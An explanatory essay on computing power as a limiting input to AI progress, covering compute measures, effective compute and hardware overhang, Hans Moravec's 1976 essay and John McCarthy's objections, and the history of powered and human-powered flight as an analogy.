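# Computing power as a limiting input to AI: Moravec's argument and the role of hardware in AI progress

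## What computing power is, and what it means for it to limit AI

Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation a machine does, either each second or over a whole job. Building an AI system takes compute along with methods, data and skilled people. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford University, argued that AI was making disappointing progress in large part because its computers were about a million times too slow. He compared the field with early aviation, where flight was nearly impossible with too weak an engine and easy with a strong enough one.

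AI developers have pledged hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that compute will continue to matter. To judge that bet, or Moravec's claim that hardware was the scarce input, we first need to be clear about what counts as "compute" and what it would mean for compute to be the limit.

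### Speed and total work

In modern AI, a computer's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Older writing on AI, including Moravec's later work, uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. The two units can only be compared roughly, because one instruction on a modern chip can set off many FLOP.

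Total work is speed multiplied by time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). A thousand such chips do a thousand times as much in a week, which would take a single chip about nineteen years. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls total work a stock, measured in FLOP, and speed a flow, measured in FLOP per second. The petaFLOP/s-day, a unit that often confuses newcomers, is a stock: it is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

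Whether speed or total computation matters depends on the job. A robot that steers by camera needs speed, because it can't use a program that takes a minute to interpret each image. Training a model has no such deadline, so a slower computer can make up the difference by running longer, as long as people are willing to wait. Moravec's factor of a million was a shortfall in speed, while most figures quoted about AI today are for total computation.

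### Training and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network gives useful outputs. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model this way, and inference compute is the calculation the finished model uses each time it runs. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but popular models run so often that most AI compute goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Within AI companies, however, Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes most of the compute spending, so a shortage may most affect the experiments from which researchers learn what to build.

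What counts as "training" has also changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first large run on general data, partly because later refinement usually added only about 1% to the total compute. In 2026 Genewein, Franklin and colleagues wrote in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the later stages had begun to match and overtake pre-training in the amount of compute used.

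Inference compute can now make a model more capable, as well as serve its users. Developers let a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for one such model, s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it used more compute per answer. The training compute needed for a capability therefore depends on how much compute is available at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, and perhaps only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. The size of this tradeoff surely varies from task to task, but the s1 results suggest that it is real.

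### Four ways to get more

A developer who wants a better model can buy chips that do more calculation per dollar, spend more money, run the chips for longer, or find algorithms that get more out of each operation. The first three raise physical compute, while the last raises algorithmic efficiency, which means that less compute is needed to reach a given performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

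The gains multiply, so improvements that look modest compound quickly. Suppose a company trains a model, then trains another two years later, and keeps its chips busy throughout both runs.

| | First run | Second run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed per dollar | 10^10 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 2× |
| Spending on chips | $2 million | $10 million | 5× |
| Length of run | 30 days | 90 days | 3× |
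| **Physical compute** | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 30× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 9 | 9× |
| **Effective compute** | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 270× |

The company performed 1.6 × 10^24 operations, but with the old methods it would have needed 1.4 × 10^25 to produce an equally good model. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for the whole field. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 in hardware, 2.5 in investment and 3 in algorithms, and round the result down to about tenfold a year.

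Run length cannot keep growing for long, since tripling it again would tie up the invented company's chips for nine months. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Bengio and colleagues estimate it at roughly threefold a year for language models, but say the evidence is consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over two years that is a range of 4 to 36, which would put the company's gain in effective compute anywhere from 120-fold to 1,080-fold. Heim and Koessler also point out that effective compute is meaningful only relative to a chosen measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on one. A method that halves the compute needed to predict text equally well may not halve the compute needed to pass a chemistry exam.

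### What a limiting input is

A bakery with an oven that bakes 100 loaves an hour, bakers who can shape 160, and flour for 300 makes 100 loaves an hour. More flour or more bakers would not raise output. A second oven would raise it to 160, at which point the bakers would be the constraint. With one oven, the oven is the limiting input, meaning the input that would speed production most if it alone increased, while more of the others would add little.

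The bakery example applies to AI in two ways. First, an input is limiting only at a given time, and once there is enough of it, another usually becomes limiting. Second, one input can substitute for another. If the owner cannot afford a second oven, the bakers might devise a thinner loaf that bakes in half the time, and a visitor who saw them studying recipes could easily conclude that the bakery was short of recipes. Moravec made much the same complaint about AI. He wrote that because researchers lacked fast machines, they had to put their effort into finding methods that needed less computation and might not exist. A shortage of compute is harder for an outsider to see than a queue for an oven, so it can be mistaken for a shortage of talent or ideas.

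### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

People who say that compute limits AI may mean one of three things. They may mean that compute is necessary, so that no one can achieve a given capability with less than some amount. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that enough of it will produce the capability with methods already known. Or they may mean that it sets the pace, so that more compute brings a result sooner, whether or not the result would eventually have come without the increase.

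A person can accept the last of these claims and reject the others. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, did so in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and he doubted that even a billionfold increase in computing power would guarantee it with the ideas of the time. But he accepted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

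Each claim also has to be tested with different evidence. A small machine that does the job disproves the claim that any higher level of computing power is necessary. A huge machine that fails with the known methods counts against sufficiency, and such failures are common. Genewein and colleagues note that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly. The claim about pace is the hardest to test. Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have all grown severalfold a year recently, so a chart of AI progress against compute would look much the same if one of the others were causing most of the progress. A case in which one input jumped while the others barely changed helps separate their effects.

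### Thresholds that move, and hardware overhang

A hardware threshold is a level of computing power below which nobody can in practice reach a given capability with known methods. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that existing infrastructure can supply from the compute that a capability requires, and treats the required compute as something algorithmic progress can lower. The capability comes within reach when the available compute at least equals the required compute, which can happen because somebody built more hardware or because somebody found a method that needs less.

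A fixed threshold would be a third quantity, M, the least compute with which any method could produce the capability, including methods nobody has thought of. Nobody knows M for capabilities such as vision or conversation. A working system shows only that M is no higher than the compute that system used. If A is below M, no method can produce the capability until hardware improves. If A is above M but below R, the hardware is already more than enough but the method is missing, a state called hardware overhang. McCarthy in effect believed that the computers of his day were in this state, though the term is newer than the 1976 exchange.

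An overhang ends differently from a shortage. Suppose the largest available training run is 10^25 FLOP and the best known method for some capability needs 10^27. If only hardware improves, the capability appears first on the largest computer in the world, at great expense. If instead somebody discovers a method that needs 10^23, the existing hardware could do the run a hundred times over, and organisations with much smaller machines could soon follow. It is therefore often possible to tell afterwards whether the field had a shortage or an overhang, but very hard to tell beforehand, because in both cases people can observe only that no one has the capability yet. A good part of the disagreement over Moravec's argument comes from this difficulty.

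The similarly named legal compute threshold is a separate concept. It is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer, such as the 10^25 FLOP line that Heim and Koessler describe in the European Union's AI Act. Legislators choose the number, and a model just above it may be no more capable than one just below it.

### The other candidates

The main alternative to computing power as the limit on AI is a lack of ideas. In *Ripples and Puddles*, a later essay, Moravec describes colleagues who thought the hardware was sufficient and unsolved conceptual problems were the obstacle. He granted that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone, megabytes per second, could overwhelm a computer. If he was right, the limiting input can differ between capabilities at the same time.

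The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is good evidence that ideas matter. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as had been available before, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. But ideas depend on compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues technical advances and estimates how many would have been possible if regulators had capped researchers' compute. A cap at the amount needed for GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, would have ruled out about half. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, adds that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, while a better idea that doesn't suit them looks like a failure. Historians may therefore find it hard to tell whether a field lacked an idea or lacked the machines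 to run it properly.

Knowledge could also be the limiting input. In AI's early decades this often meant facts and rules that people wrote into programs by hand; now it mostly means training data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and say that training sets are already approaching that size. Compute can partly make up for a shortage of data. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own training examples, which increases the demand for chips. Where answers are hard to check, as in creative writing or strategic planning, training on generated examples risks compounding their errors.

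The last input is the labour of researchers, who are needed to produce everything else on the list. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that research gets harder as the field uses up its easier discoveries, so that the same rate of progress takes more and more effort. Extra researchers might supply that effort, but they would also need computers to run their experiments. How far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, or the reverse, is still disputed.

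A historical case can help settle some of this if we can answer three questions from the record. Which input was scarce at the time, judging by which one brought the result when it increased? Was there a level of hardware below which people tried and failed? If so, did they get past it with faster chips, more money, or longer runs, or lower it with a method that needed less computing power?

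## Moravec's 1976 essay and McCarthy's reply

Moravec came to his view of computing power while trying to make a robot see. The robot was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled machine the size of a card table that carried a television camera. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how an operator on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon. The university's AI laboratory, which McCarthy ran, got it for free, and most of the students who worked on it soon moved on to something else. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), his doctoral thesis, describes the cart as less well supported than the laboratory's other robotics work. At one point he needed a $4,000 television transmitter, about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the cart's hardware. McCarthy agreed to buy it once Moravec had shown he could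 do some computer vision.

The computer was a Digital Equipment Corporation PDP-10, which ran about a million instructions a second and had to be shared among the laboratory's researchers. Moravec writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s it was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision (judging distance by comparing pictures from two positions) in real time, and further still from matching a whole nervous system. Most people in AI thought that what the field lacked was theory. McCarthy, who was also Moravec's adviser, joked that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec first wrote down his disagreement in 1974, and the version that became known is dated 12 May 1976.

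### Why Moravec expected intelligence to be easy

The essay begins with the evolution of intelligence in animals, which seems to have happened more than once, in octopuses and squid on one branch of the animal kingdom and in mammals and birds on another. Birds also do much of their learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec took this repetition as a sign that intelligence is not a fluke, and so may be easier to build than people assumed.

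He also proposed an explanation of how evolution managed it. To find the best arrangement of many parts, a designer has to examine exponentially more possibilities as the number of parts grows. If each of 30 parts can take two forms, there are about a billion combinations. A designer who settles five parts at a time, building each group on the last, examines only 32 combinations at each of six stages, or 192 in all. The resulting design works, but it will probably use more parts than the best one.

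In Moravec's argument, computing power matters because it lets inefficient programs work. With enough of it, engineers could build clumsy programs, compare them by experiment, and use them to help write better ones. Without it, they have to look for an efficient design from the start, like would-be aviators with an underpowered engine.

### Two estimates of the gap

To find out how much power was enough, Moravec started with the part of the nervous system that physiologists understood best, the layers of cells near the retina. These cells apply simple operations to an image, such as finding edges. About a million fibres run through the optic nerve, so he treated the image as having a million points, or pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that applies one simple operation, so he assumed that it applies a thousand of them to each image. The eye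 can process about ten images a second. This gives

1,000 operations per image × 10 images per second = 10,000 million-pixel operations per second.

On the PDP-10, a carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds, and the machine could do only one operation at a time, so its rate was 1/160 of an operation per second. The ratio is 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec divided this by ten because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded the result down to 100,000.

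The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the figure of a thousand operations, because he simply assumed that the deeper parts of the visual system compute as intensively as the retina. The computer's 160 seconds may also be longer than necessary. At a million instructions a second, that is 160 instructions per pixel, which seems a lot for his example of subtracting the local average brightness.

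His other estimate used a measure that applies to any device. Moravec reasoned that things that compute a lot change in ways that are hard to predict, while a rock, which is always predictable, computes nothing. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its compute power is log₂N / t, in bits per second.

In one microsecond the PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (registers that hold numbers during a calculation) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions give the same result in any order. Moravec took the extreme case, in which order never matters, and divided the number of outcomes after a second by the number of ways to order a million instructions. In bits, this subtracts 18.5 million and leaves 8.5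 million. Data arriving from disks would add a little, so he put the machine's limit at about 10^7 bits per second.

Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change a thousand times a second. That comes to 4 × 10^13 bits per second, four million times the PDP-10's figure, though Moravec put the ratio at about a million.

Moravec thought the two estimates supported each other. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, as Moravec (1978) pointed out in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, so a gap of 100,000 for vision implies a gap of a million for the whole brain. Even without the rounding, the two estimates differ by less than a factor of three. But the information measure depends heavily on which possible uses of the computer are counted. Moravec counted every way evolution might have wired the brain's neurons,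 but only the fixed set of instructions for the PDP-10. He noted that if somebody could rewire the computer's components for each task, they would be capable of about 10^12 bits per second. The table divides the brain's 4 × 10^13 by his figures for different ways of using the machine.

| Use of the PDP-10 | Bits per second | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Components rewired for each task | 10^12 | 40 |
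| Whole machine, best possible code | 10^7 | 4 million |
| One user's share, best possible code | 10^6 | 40 million |
| One user's share, ordinary programming language | 10^5 | 400 million |
| One user's share, interpreted program | 10^4 | 4 billion |

Moravec defended his choice of the second row by arguing that writing a program is much easier than building a circuit. That is a fair answer for a researcher in 1976, but it means that a large part of the gap comes from choosing programs for convenience. The measure also gives higher scores for unpredictability, whether or not it is useful, so a device that jumped at random among its states would get the highest possible score. Moravec later based his estimates on a closer study of the retina instead.

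The vision estimate is better evidence because it compares people and computers on roughly the same task. Even if the estimate was a hundred times too high, the PDP-10 was still a thousand times too slow to match human vision.

### A million dollars in ten years

Moravec thought engineers could close the gap by about 1986. He found that a transistor cost about $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, by which time manufacturers were putting many on a single chip. With gains in speed and reliability included, the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall faster for a while, because manufacturers had begun putting small processors into stoves and washing machines and would soon put them into cars, and earlier mass markets had brought sudden drops in price. He forecast that computing would become 100 times cheaper in the next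 five years and 10 times cheaper in the five after that.

In 1976, about $1,000 bought a small processor, the LSI-11, with enough memory to make a machine somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10. Moravec estimated that a million of these would match a brain, at a cost of a billion dollars. After a thousandfold fall in price, they would cost a million dollars. At the old rate that fall would take fifteen years, so his ten-year date depends on the boom in small processors making prices fall faster. By 1978, in *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec was projecting a 10,000-fold fall over twenty years, which is the old rate, and he later changed his dates again.

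Much of the essay concerns a network to link many separate computers so that they can work together as one fast computer. Moravec planned for up to a million processors, though he thought a thousand fast ones would be enough. He extended K. E. Batcher's design for a sorting network, a circuit that puts a list of numbers in order through many simple comparisons. Each processor sends a message marked with a destination and a priority. The network sorts the messages by destination, delivers to each processor the most urgent one addressed to it, and signals to each sender whether its message got through. The network hardware per processor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Moravec counted about four chips per processor for 1,024 processors and about thirteen for a million, and estimated that a message would cross the larger network in three to six microseconds.

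Programmers later found that it was hard to get the full speed out of linked processors. In his reply to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec recalled spending part of 1992 trying to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen approaches and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. That machine joined its processors in a grid, which was slow for this kind of work, and the more flexible network he had proposed might have done better. Still, the result suggests that his price forecast, which added up the speeds of many processors, overstated the speed a programmer could have used.

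### How a shortage distorts research

In the last part of the essay, titled "Bombast", Moravec claims that the shortage of computing power was misdirecting the field's effort by "creating problems where there are none". Researchers looking for methods that needed less computation could end up struggling with difficulties that came from saving computation and had little to do with vision or language.

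The clearest example is in Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a less technical version of the essay. His program for driving the cart needed several minutes of computing for each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, which took hours. Many of his better ideas needed 10 or 100 times as much computing and would have taken days or weeks to test. One was to take pictures more often than once every two feet. He thought this was almost certain to help, and it needed very little new programming, but he could not reasonably try it. Because the machine was slow, he tended to test the ideas that needed less computing.

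Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was plain, so he had to explain why his colleagues rarely discussed it. In the early days, he wrote, many had suspected that their computers were much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years while the results stayed "embarrassingly sparse". He thought that researchers had stopped raising the matter because they were thinking wishfully, felt that nothing could be done, and feared that funders would decide AI was impractical. He also blamed snobbery among influential people in the field, who he wrote wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and disdained the suggestion that its problems were ones of engineering and scale.

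Moravec gives no evidence about anyone's motives, and colleagues who merely disagreed with him would have behaved in much the same way. In 1998 he told Hanson that the disbelief of McCarthy and others was a minor reason why AI researchers had slow machines. The major reason, he said, was money, because all the funds spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

Moravec's remark about the tenfold improvements also counts against his own argument. If computers had become so much faster and AI had little to show for it, hardware might not have been the problem. One answer is that a machine a million times too slow is still far too slow after a hundredfold improvement. Moravec offers another in his 2004 recollections, where he says that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about one MIPS for twenty years. If so, computing had become cheaper but not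 faster for the people who needed speed, and the field had not yet tested whether faster computers would help.

### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of brief notes. The file is dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay's date. McCarthy shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted his conclusions.

McCarthy's opening objection was that even a billionfold increase in speed, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for, might not be enough without new ideas. Moravec had not quite promised that speed alone would be enough, since he expected faster machines to help people find new ideas. Later events have not contradicted McCarthy. A billion PDP-10s would carry out about 10^15 instructions a second, roughly the speed of four A100 chips, ignoring the difference in units. Developers train today's language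 models with far more computing power than that, but they also use the Transformer and other methods from later decades, so these models are not evidence that the ideas of 1976 would have been enough.

McCarthy's belief that existing computers were fast enough, which he qualified with a "perhaps" for vision, is harder to test, because he could always explain a failure by saying that nobody had yet written the right program. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

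This assumes that people do the task with little computation, whereas on Moravec's figures the brain does an enormous amount. The disagreement is over whether the brain needs that much, and Moravec's essay gives arguments on both sides. He says that nervous systems ought to be efficient, because unnecessary neurons waste energy and natural selection would remove them. He also says that evolution builds in stages and so produces designs with more parts than necessary, and that something equivalent to a human but vastly smaller could presumably exist. He therefore accepted that McCarthy's small program might exist, but thought that people would take too long to find it.

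A shortage of memory is in some ways a more serious objection to McCarthy than a shortage of speed, because a user can wait for a slow program, but a program cannot use knowledge it has no room to store. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, a little over a megabyte. Disks could have held more, but using them would have made programs slower.

McCarthy argued in his notes that the neural nets found in every complex animal are no argument for building them, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. If that is right, it helps Moravec's case, since the path from simple animals to intelligent ones would have taken only a small part of that time.

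McCarthy objected most bluntly to Moravec's statement that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, which he called "simply false". He seems to have been right. Moravec does not list the solutions. Chess has one in principle, examining every line of play to the end, but there are so many positions that a millionfold increase in speed would not make it practical. Nobody in 1976 could have written a program that understood a story or used common sense, even an absurdly slow one. Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence in Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, and in the 1978 version.

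Moravec had cited chess and the recognition of images, speech and handwriting as fields where progress followed hardware. The economist Robin Hanson later objected that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. He also granted that if a few researchers got an enormous amount of computing power overnight, other bottlenecks would appear.

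### Running a program and finding one

In his last comment, McCarthy used Moravec's own arithmetic against him. At 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to a million-pixel picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The KL-10, a newer model five times as fast, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy wrote that Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time, so he should be able to demonstrate the brute-force solution to vision.

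This is a very strong reply to the claim that such a solution was known. A program that saw as well as a person but took two days per picture would have astonished the field, and if Moravec had known how to write it, he could have run it. His estimate covers the number of operations the visual system performs, but not which operations they are or how to combine their results into a description of a scene.

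The same arithmetic shows why he would have had trouble finding out. Suppose a researcher begins with a poor vision program and needs to revise it a hundred times, testing each version on twenty pictures. At 44 hours a picture, the tests would take ten years on a PDP-10 running day and night with no other users. On the KL-10 they would take two years, and on a computer a million times faster than the PDP-10, about five minutes. McCarthy cited the computer time Moravec had already used as evidence that enough was available for the demonstration, but that time would have covered only a handful of pictures.

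A slow machine can therefore be fast enough to run a known method but too slow for the trial and error needed to find one. Moravec ran into the same problem with his proposed network of processors. He thought simulating it on an ordinary computer would be almost useless, because the simulation would be so slow that he could try only trivial programs, and those would reveal little about how people would use the real network.

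The cart's later history supports both men. By 1980, as Moravec reported in his thesis, his program had driven it through several 20-metre indoor courses, moving about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes and taking about five hours per course. The slow pace fits Moravec's argument, but a slow computer had still handled a modest vision task, as McCarthy would have predicted, thanks to a new idea. An earlier program, which compared the views as the cart rolled forward, had settled on the wrong answer 10 to 20 percent of the time. Then Moravec noticed that some lizards he kept swayed their heads from side to side before they pounced on a fly. He built a mechanism to slide the camera sideways in the same way, and the extra views solved most of the problem.

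Outdoors, the cart swerved around two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec attributed the poorer performance to harsh lighting and to shadows that moved while the cart crept along. Running the program for longer could not have solved the problem of the moving shadows, because the scene was changing while the computer was still analyzing it.

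## The comparison with powered flight

Moravec's 1976 essay compares AI with the history of aviation. Birds had always shown that heavy things could fly, but would-be aviators failed for decades until engines improved. He thought AI was still in its decades of failure. The comparison ends with the essay's best-known sentence, "With enough power anything will fly."

Many later accounts give the line as "With enough horsepower, anything will fly." The change is easy to make because people often call a computer's speed its horsepower. For example, the Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* says, in a passage unrelated to aircraft, that early computers lacked the "raw horsepower" to play with children's blocks. But Moravec was writing about the ratio of power to weight, and a horsepower figure means little unless we also know the weight the engine has to lift.

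*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) gives a livelier modern version of the comparison, in which the AI researchers of the 1970s build ornithopters (aircraft that flap their wings) and fuss over lift-to-drag ratios, when the answer was to strap a massive engine to a plank. Albanie is partly joking, but his version has the history nearly backwards. Samuel Langley failed with the best aircraft engine of 1903, while the Wright brothers succeeded after spending much of the previous two years measuring lift and drag.

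### What Moravec claimed

The comparison combines several claims of varying strength. One is that animals prove the goal is reachable. Birds, bats and insects fly, so flight was possible, and brains think, so a thinking machine should be possible too. In the 1978 version, Moravec went further and argued that anything natural evolution has produced cannot be impossibly hard to design. Natural examples are reasonable evidence that a goal can be reached, but they give little guidance about how to reach it. Ornithopter builders copied birds and failed, while the successful aeroplane had fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has.

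He also claimed that the difficulty of flight depends largely on power. With too little, flight is "heartbreakingly difficult", and with enough "a shingle will fly". His examples of too little power were Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and "current attempts at man powered flight". Later accounts often go further than he did and describe a threshold of power below which success is impossible.

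Moravec's last claim was that engineers refine an aeroplane best after some experience with poor ones, and that designing the ideal aeroplane from first principles is a slow way to get one. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* does not take up the comparison.

### How much power an aeroplane needs

In steady level flight, the lift from the wings equals the aircraft's weight, and the thrust from the propeller equals the drag, which is the air's resistance. If a wing gives ten units of lift for each unit of drag, its lift-to-drag ratio is ten, and the thrust need only be a tenth of the weight. Power is force times speed. Since a propeller wastes some of the power it receives, the engine has to supply

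engine power = (weight × speed) / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency).

For a machine that weighs 340 kg and flies at 50 km/h, weight times speed is about 62 horsepower. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 7 and a propeller that turns 75% of the engine's power into thrust, the engine must supply about 12 horsepower. With a ratio of 3 and a propeller efficiency of 50%, it must supply about 41.

Each aircraft therefore needs a minimum amount of engine power to stay up, but a designer can change every term on the right-hand side. *1. Physics*, a Plane & Pilot magazine article on small aircraft, says that ultralights with very large wings fly reasonably well on 40 horsepower, while craft with small wings or none need at least 100.

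One early design does fit Moravec's account of failure for lack of power. In 1842 William Henson and John Stringfellow patented a passenger-carrying "aerial steam carriage" in England, which never flew. They expected it to weigh about 1,400 kg and fly at 80 km/h on 50 horsepower. Its weight times its speed is about 400 horsepower, so to fly on 50, its lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by its propeller efficiency would have had to reach about 8. Sixty years later, the Wright brothers achieved a little over 5.

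### Langley's models and his piloted machine

Langley's steam-powered aircraft are a strange example of failure, because two of them flew. In May 1896 his Aerodrome No. 5, an unmanned model with a wingspan of about four metres and an engine of about one horsepower, flew more than 800 metres in 90 seconds. Moravec may have been thinking of the earlier models, which had failed in tests from 1894 onward, partly because it was hard to get enough power from a light steam engine.

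The US Army then gave Langley $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. No existing engine was good enough. Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, promised one but could not make it powerful enough, so Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt Balzer's design into a 52-horsepower petrol engine. For years no other engine matched its ratio of power to weight. In October and December 1903, Manly tried to fly the machine from the roof of a houseboat on the Potomac River, and both times it fell into the water immediately after launch.

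With its pilot, the machine weighed about 340 kg. To stay up at 50 km/h, it needed a lift-to-drag ratio times propeller efficiency of only 1.2, which even a crude design could reach. Langley blamed the launching gear for the failure. Many historians blame the structure, because he had enlarged a successful model to nearly four times its size, and a frame that is strong enough in a small model can be too weak in a large one. The pilot, Manly, also had little means of keeping the wings level and had never flown any aircraft. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, a rival of the Wrights, got the machine briefly into the air, and the Smithsonian cited this as proof that the 1903 design could have flown. But Curtiss had altered the machine, and the Smithsonian published a list of the changes in 1942.

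### The Wrights

Nine days after Manly's second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres. Their machine weighed about as much as Langley's, but its engine produced about 12 horsepower, less than a quarter of the power of his.

They made up the difference by measuring. Their 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes in it. They also worked out that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, and designed one that turned roughly three quarters of the engine's power into thrust. From these results they calculated that about 8 horsepower would be enough. No car maker would supply a light enough engine, so they and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one.

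The Wrights also learned to steer. Clément Ader claimed that his steam-powered Éole had hopped about 50 metres in France in 1890, but its pilot had no way to control its direction. The Wrights thought balance was the main unsolved problem. They used wires to twist the wings, so that one side lifted more than the other, and linked the twist to a movable rudder. By the end of 1902 they had practised in hundreds of glides. More power would not have made up for a lack of control, because a bigger engine does not stop an aircraft from rolling over and diving.

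The Wrights' history does not fit well with Moravec's claim about the order of work, because they did much of their refinement before their first powered flight. It also partly supports him, because they learned a great deal from easily repeated trials of poor aircraft. They could run these trials without an engine because gravity supplies a glider's power as it descends. A glider and pilot weighing 100 kg and sinking one metre a second get about 1.3 horsepower from gravity.

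### The Gossamer Condor

Moravec's other example of difficulty, human-powered flight, went out of date within about fifteen months. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile apart. Several teams built machines that could fly roughly straight, but none completed the course until 23 August 1977, when the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor around it and won £50,000 for the team led by the American engineer Paul MacCready. The 1978 version of Moravec's essay still lists human-powered flight among the failures.

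MacCready's starting idea follows from the power formula. If a hang glider is made three times as large in every dimension without becoming heavier, its wing area is nine times as great. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so the larger glider can stay up at a third of the speed. Because its shape is about the same, so is its lift-to-drag ratio, and it therefore needs a third of the power. If a glider and pilot weighing 90 kg need 1.2 horsepower, the enlarged version needs 0.4, which a fit cyclist can produce for several minutes. The hard part was enlarging the glider without adding weight. MacCready's team did it with thin aluminium tubing, wire and plastic film, building an aircraft with a 29-metre wingspan that weighed about 32 kg without its pilot.

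The following table applies the formula to the four machines. The last column is weight times speed divided by engine power, which is the minimum product of lift-to-drag ratio and propeller efficiency that each machine needed to stay in the air.

| Machine | Flying weight | Speed | Power | Design quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's No. 5, 1896 | 12 kg | 40 km/h | 1 hp | 1.8 |
| Langley's piloted machine, 1903 | 340 kg | 50 km/h (assumed) | 52 hp | 1.2 |
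| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 340 kg | 50 km/h | 12 hp | 5.2 |
| Gossamer Condor, 1977 | 95 kg | 17 km/h | 0.35 hp | 17 |

The weights and speeds are rounded, so only large differences in the last column are meaningful. The Condor flew on about a thirty-fourth of the Flyer's power. A factor of a little over three came from better wings and a better propeller, and a factor of more than ten came from lower weight and speed. The minimum power needed to carry a person through the air had fallen a long way, but partly because the Condor did an easier job. It could fly only in nearly still air and was not a practical means of transport.

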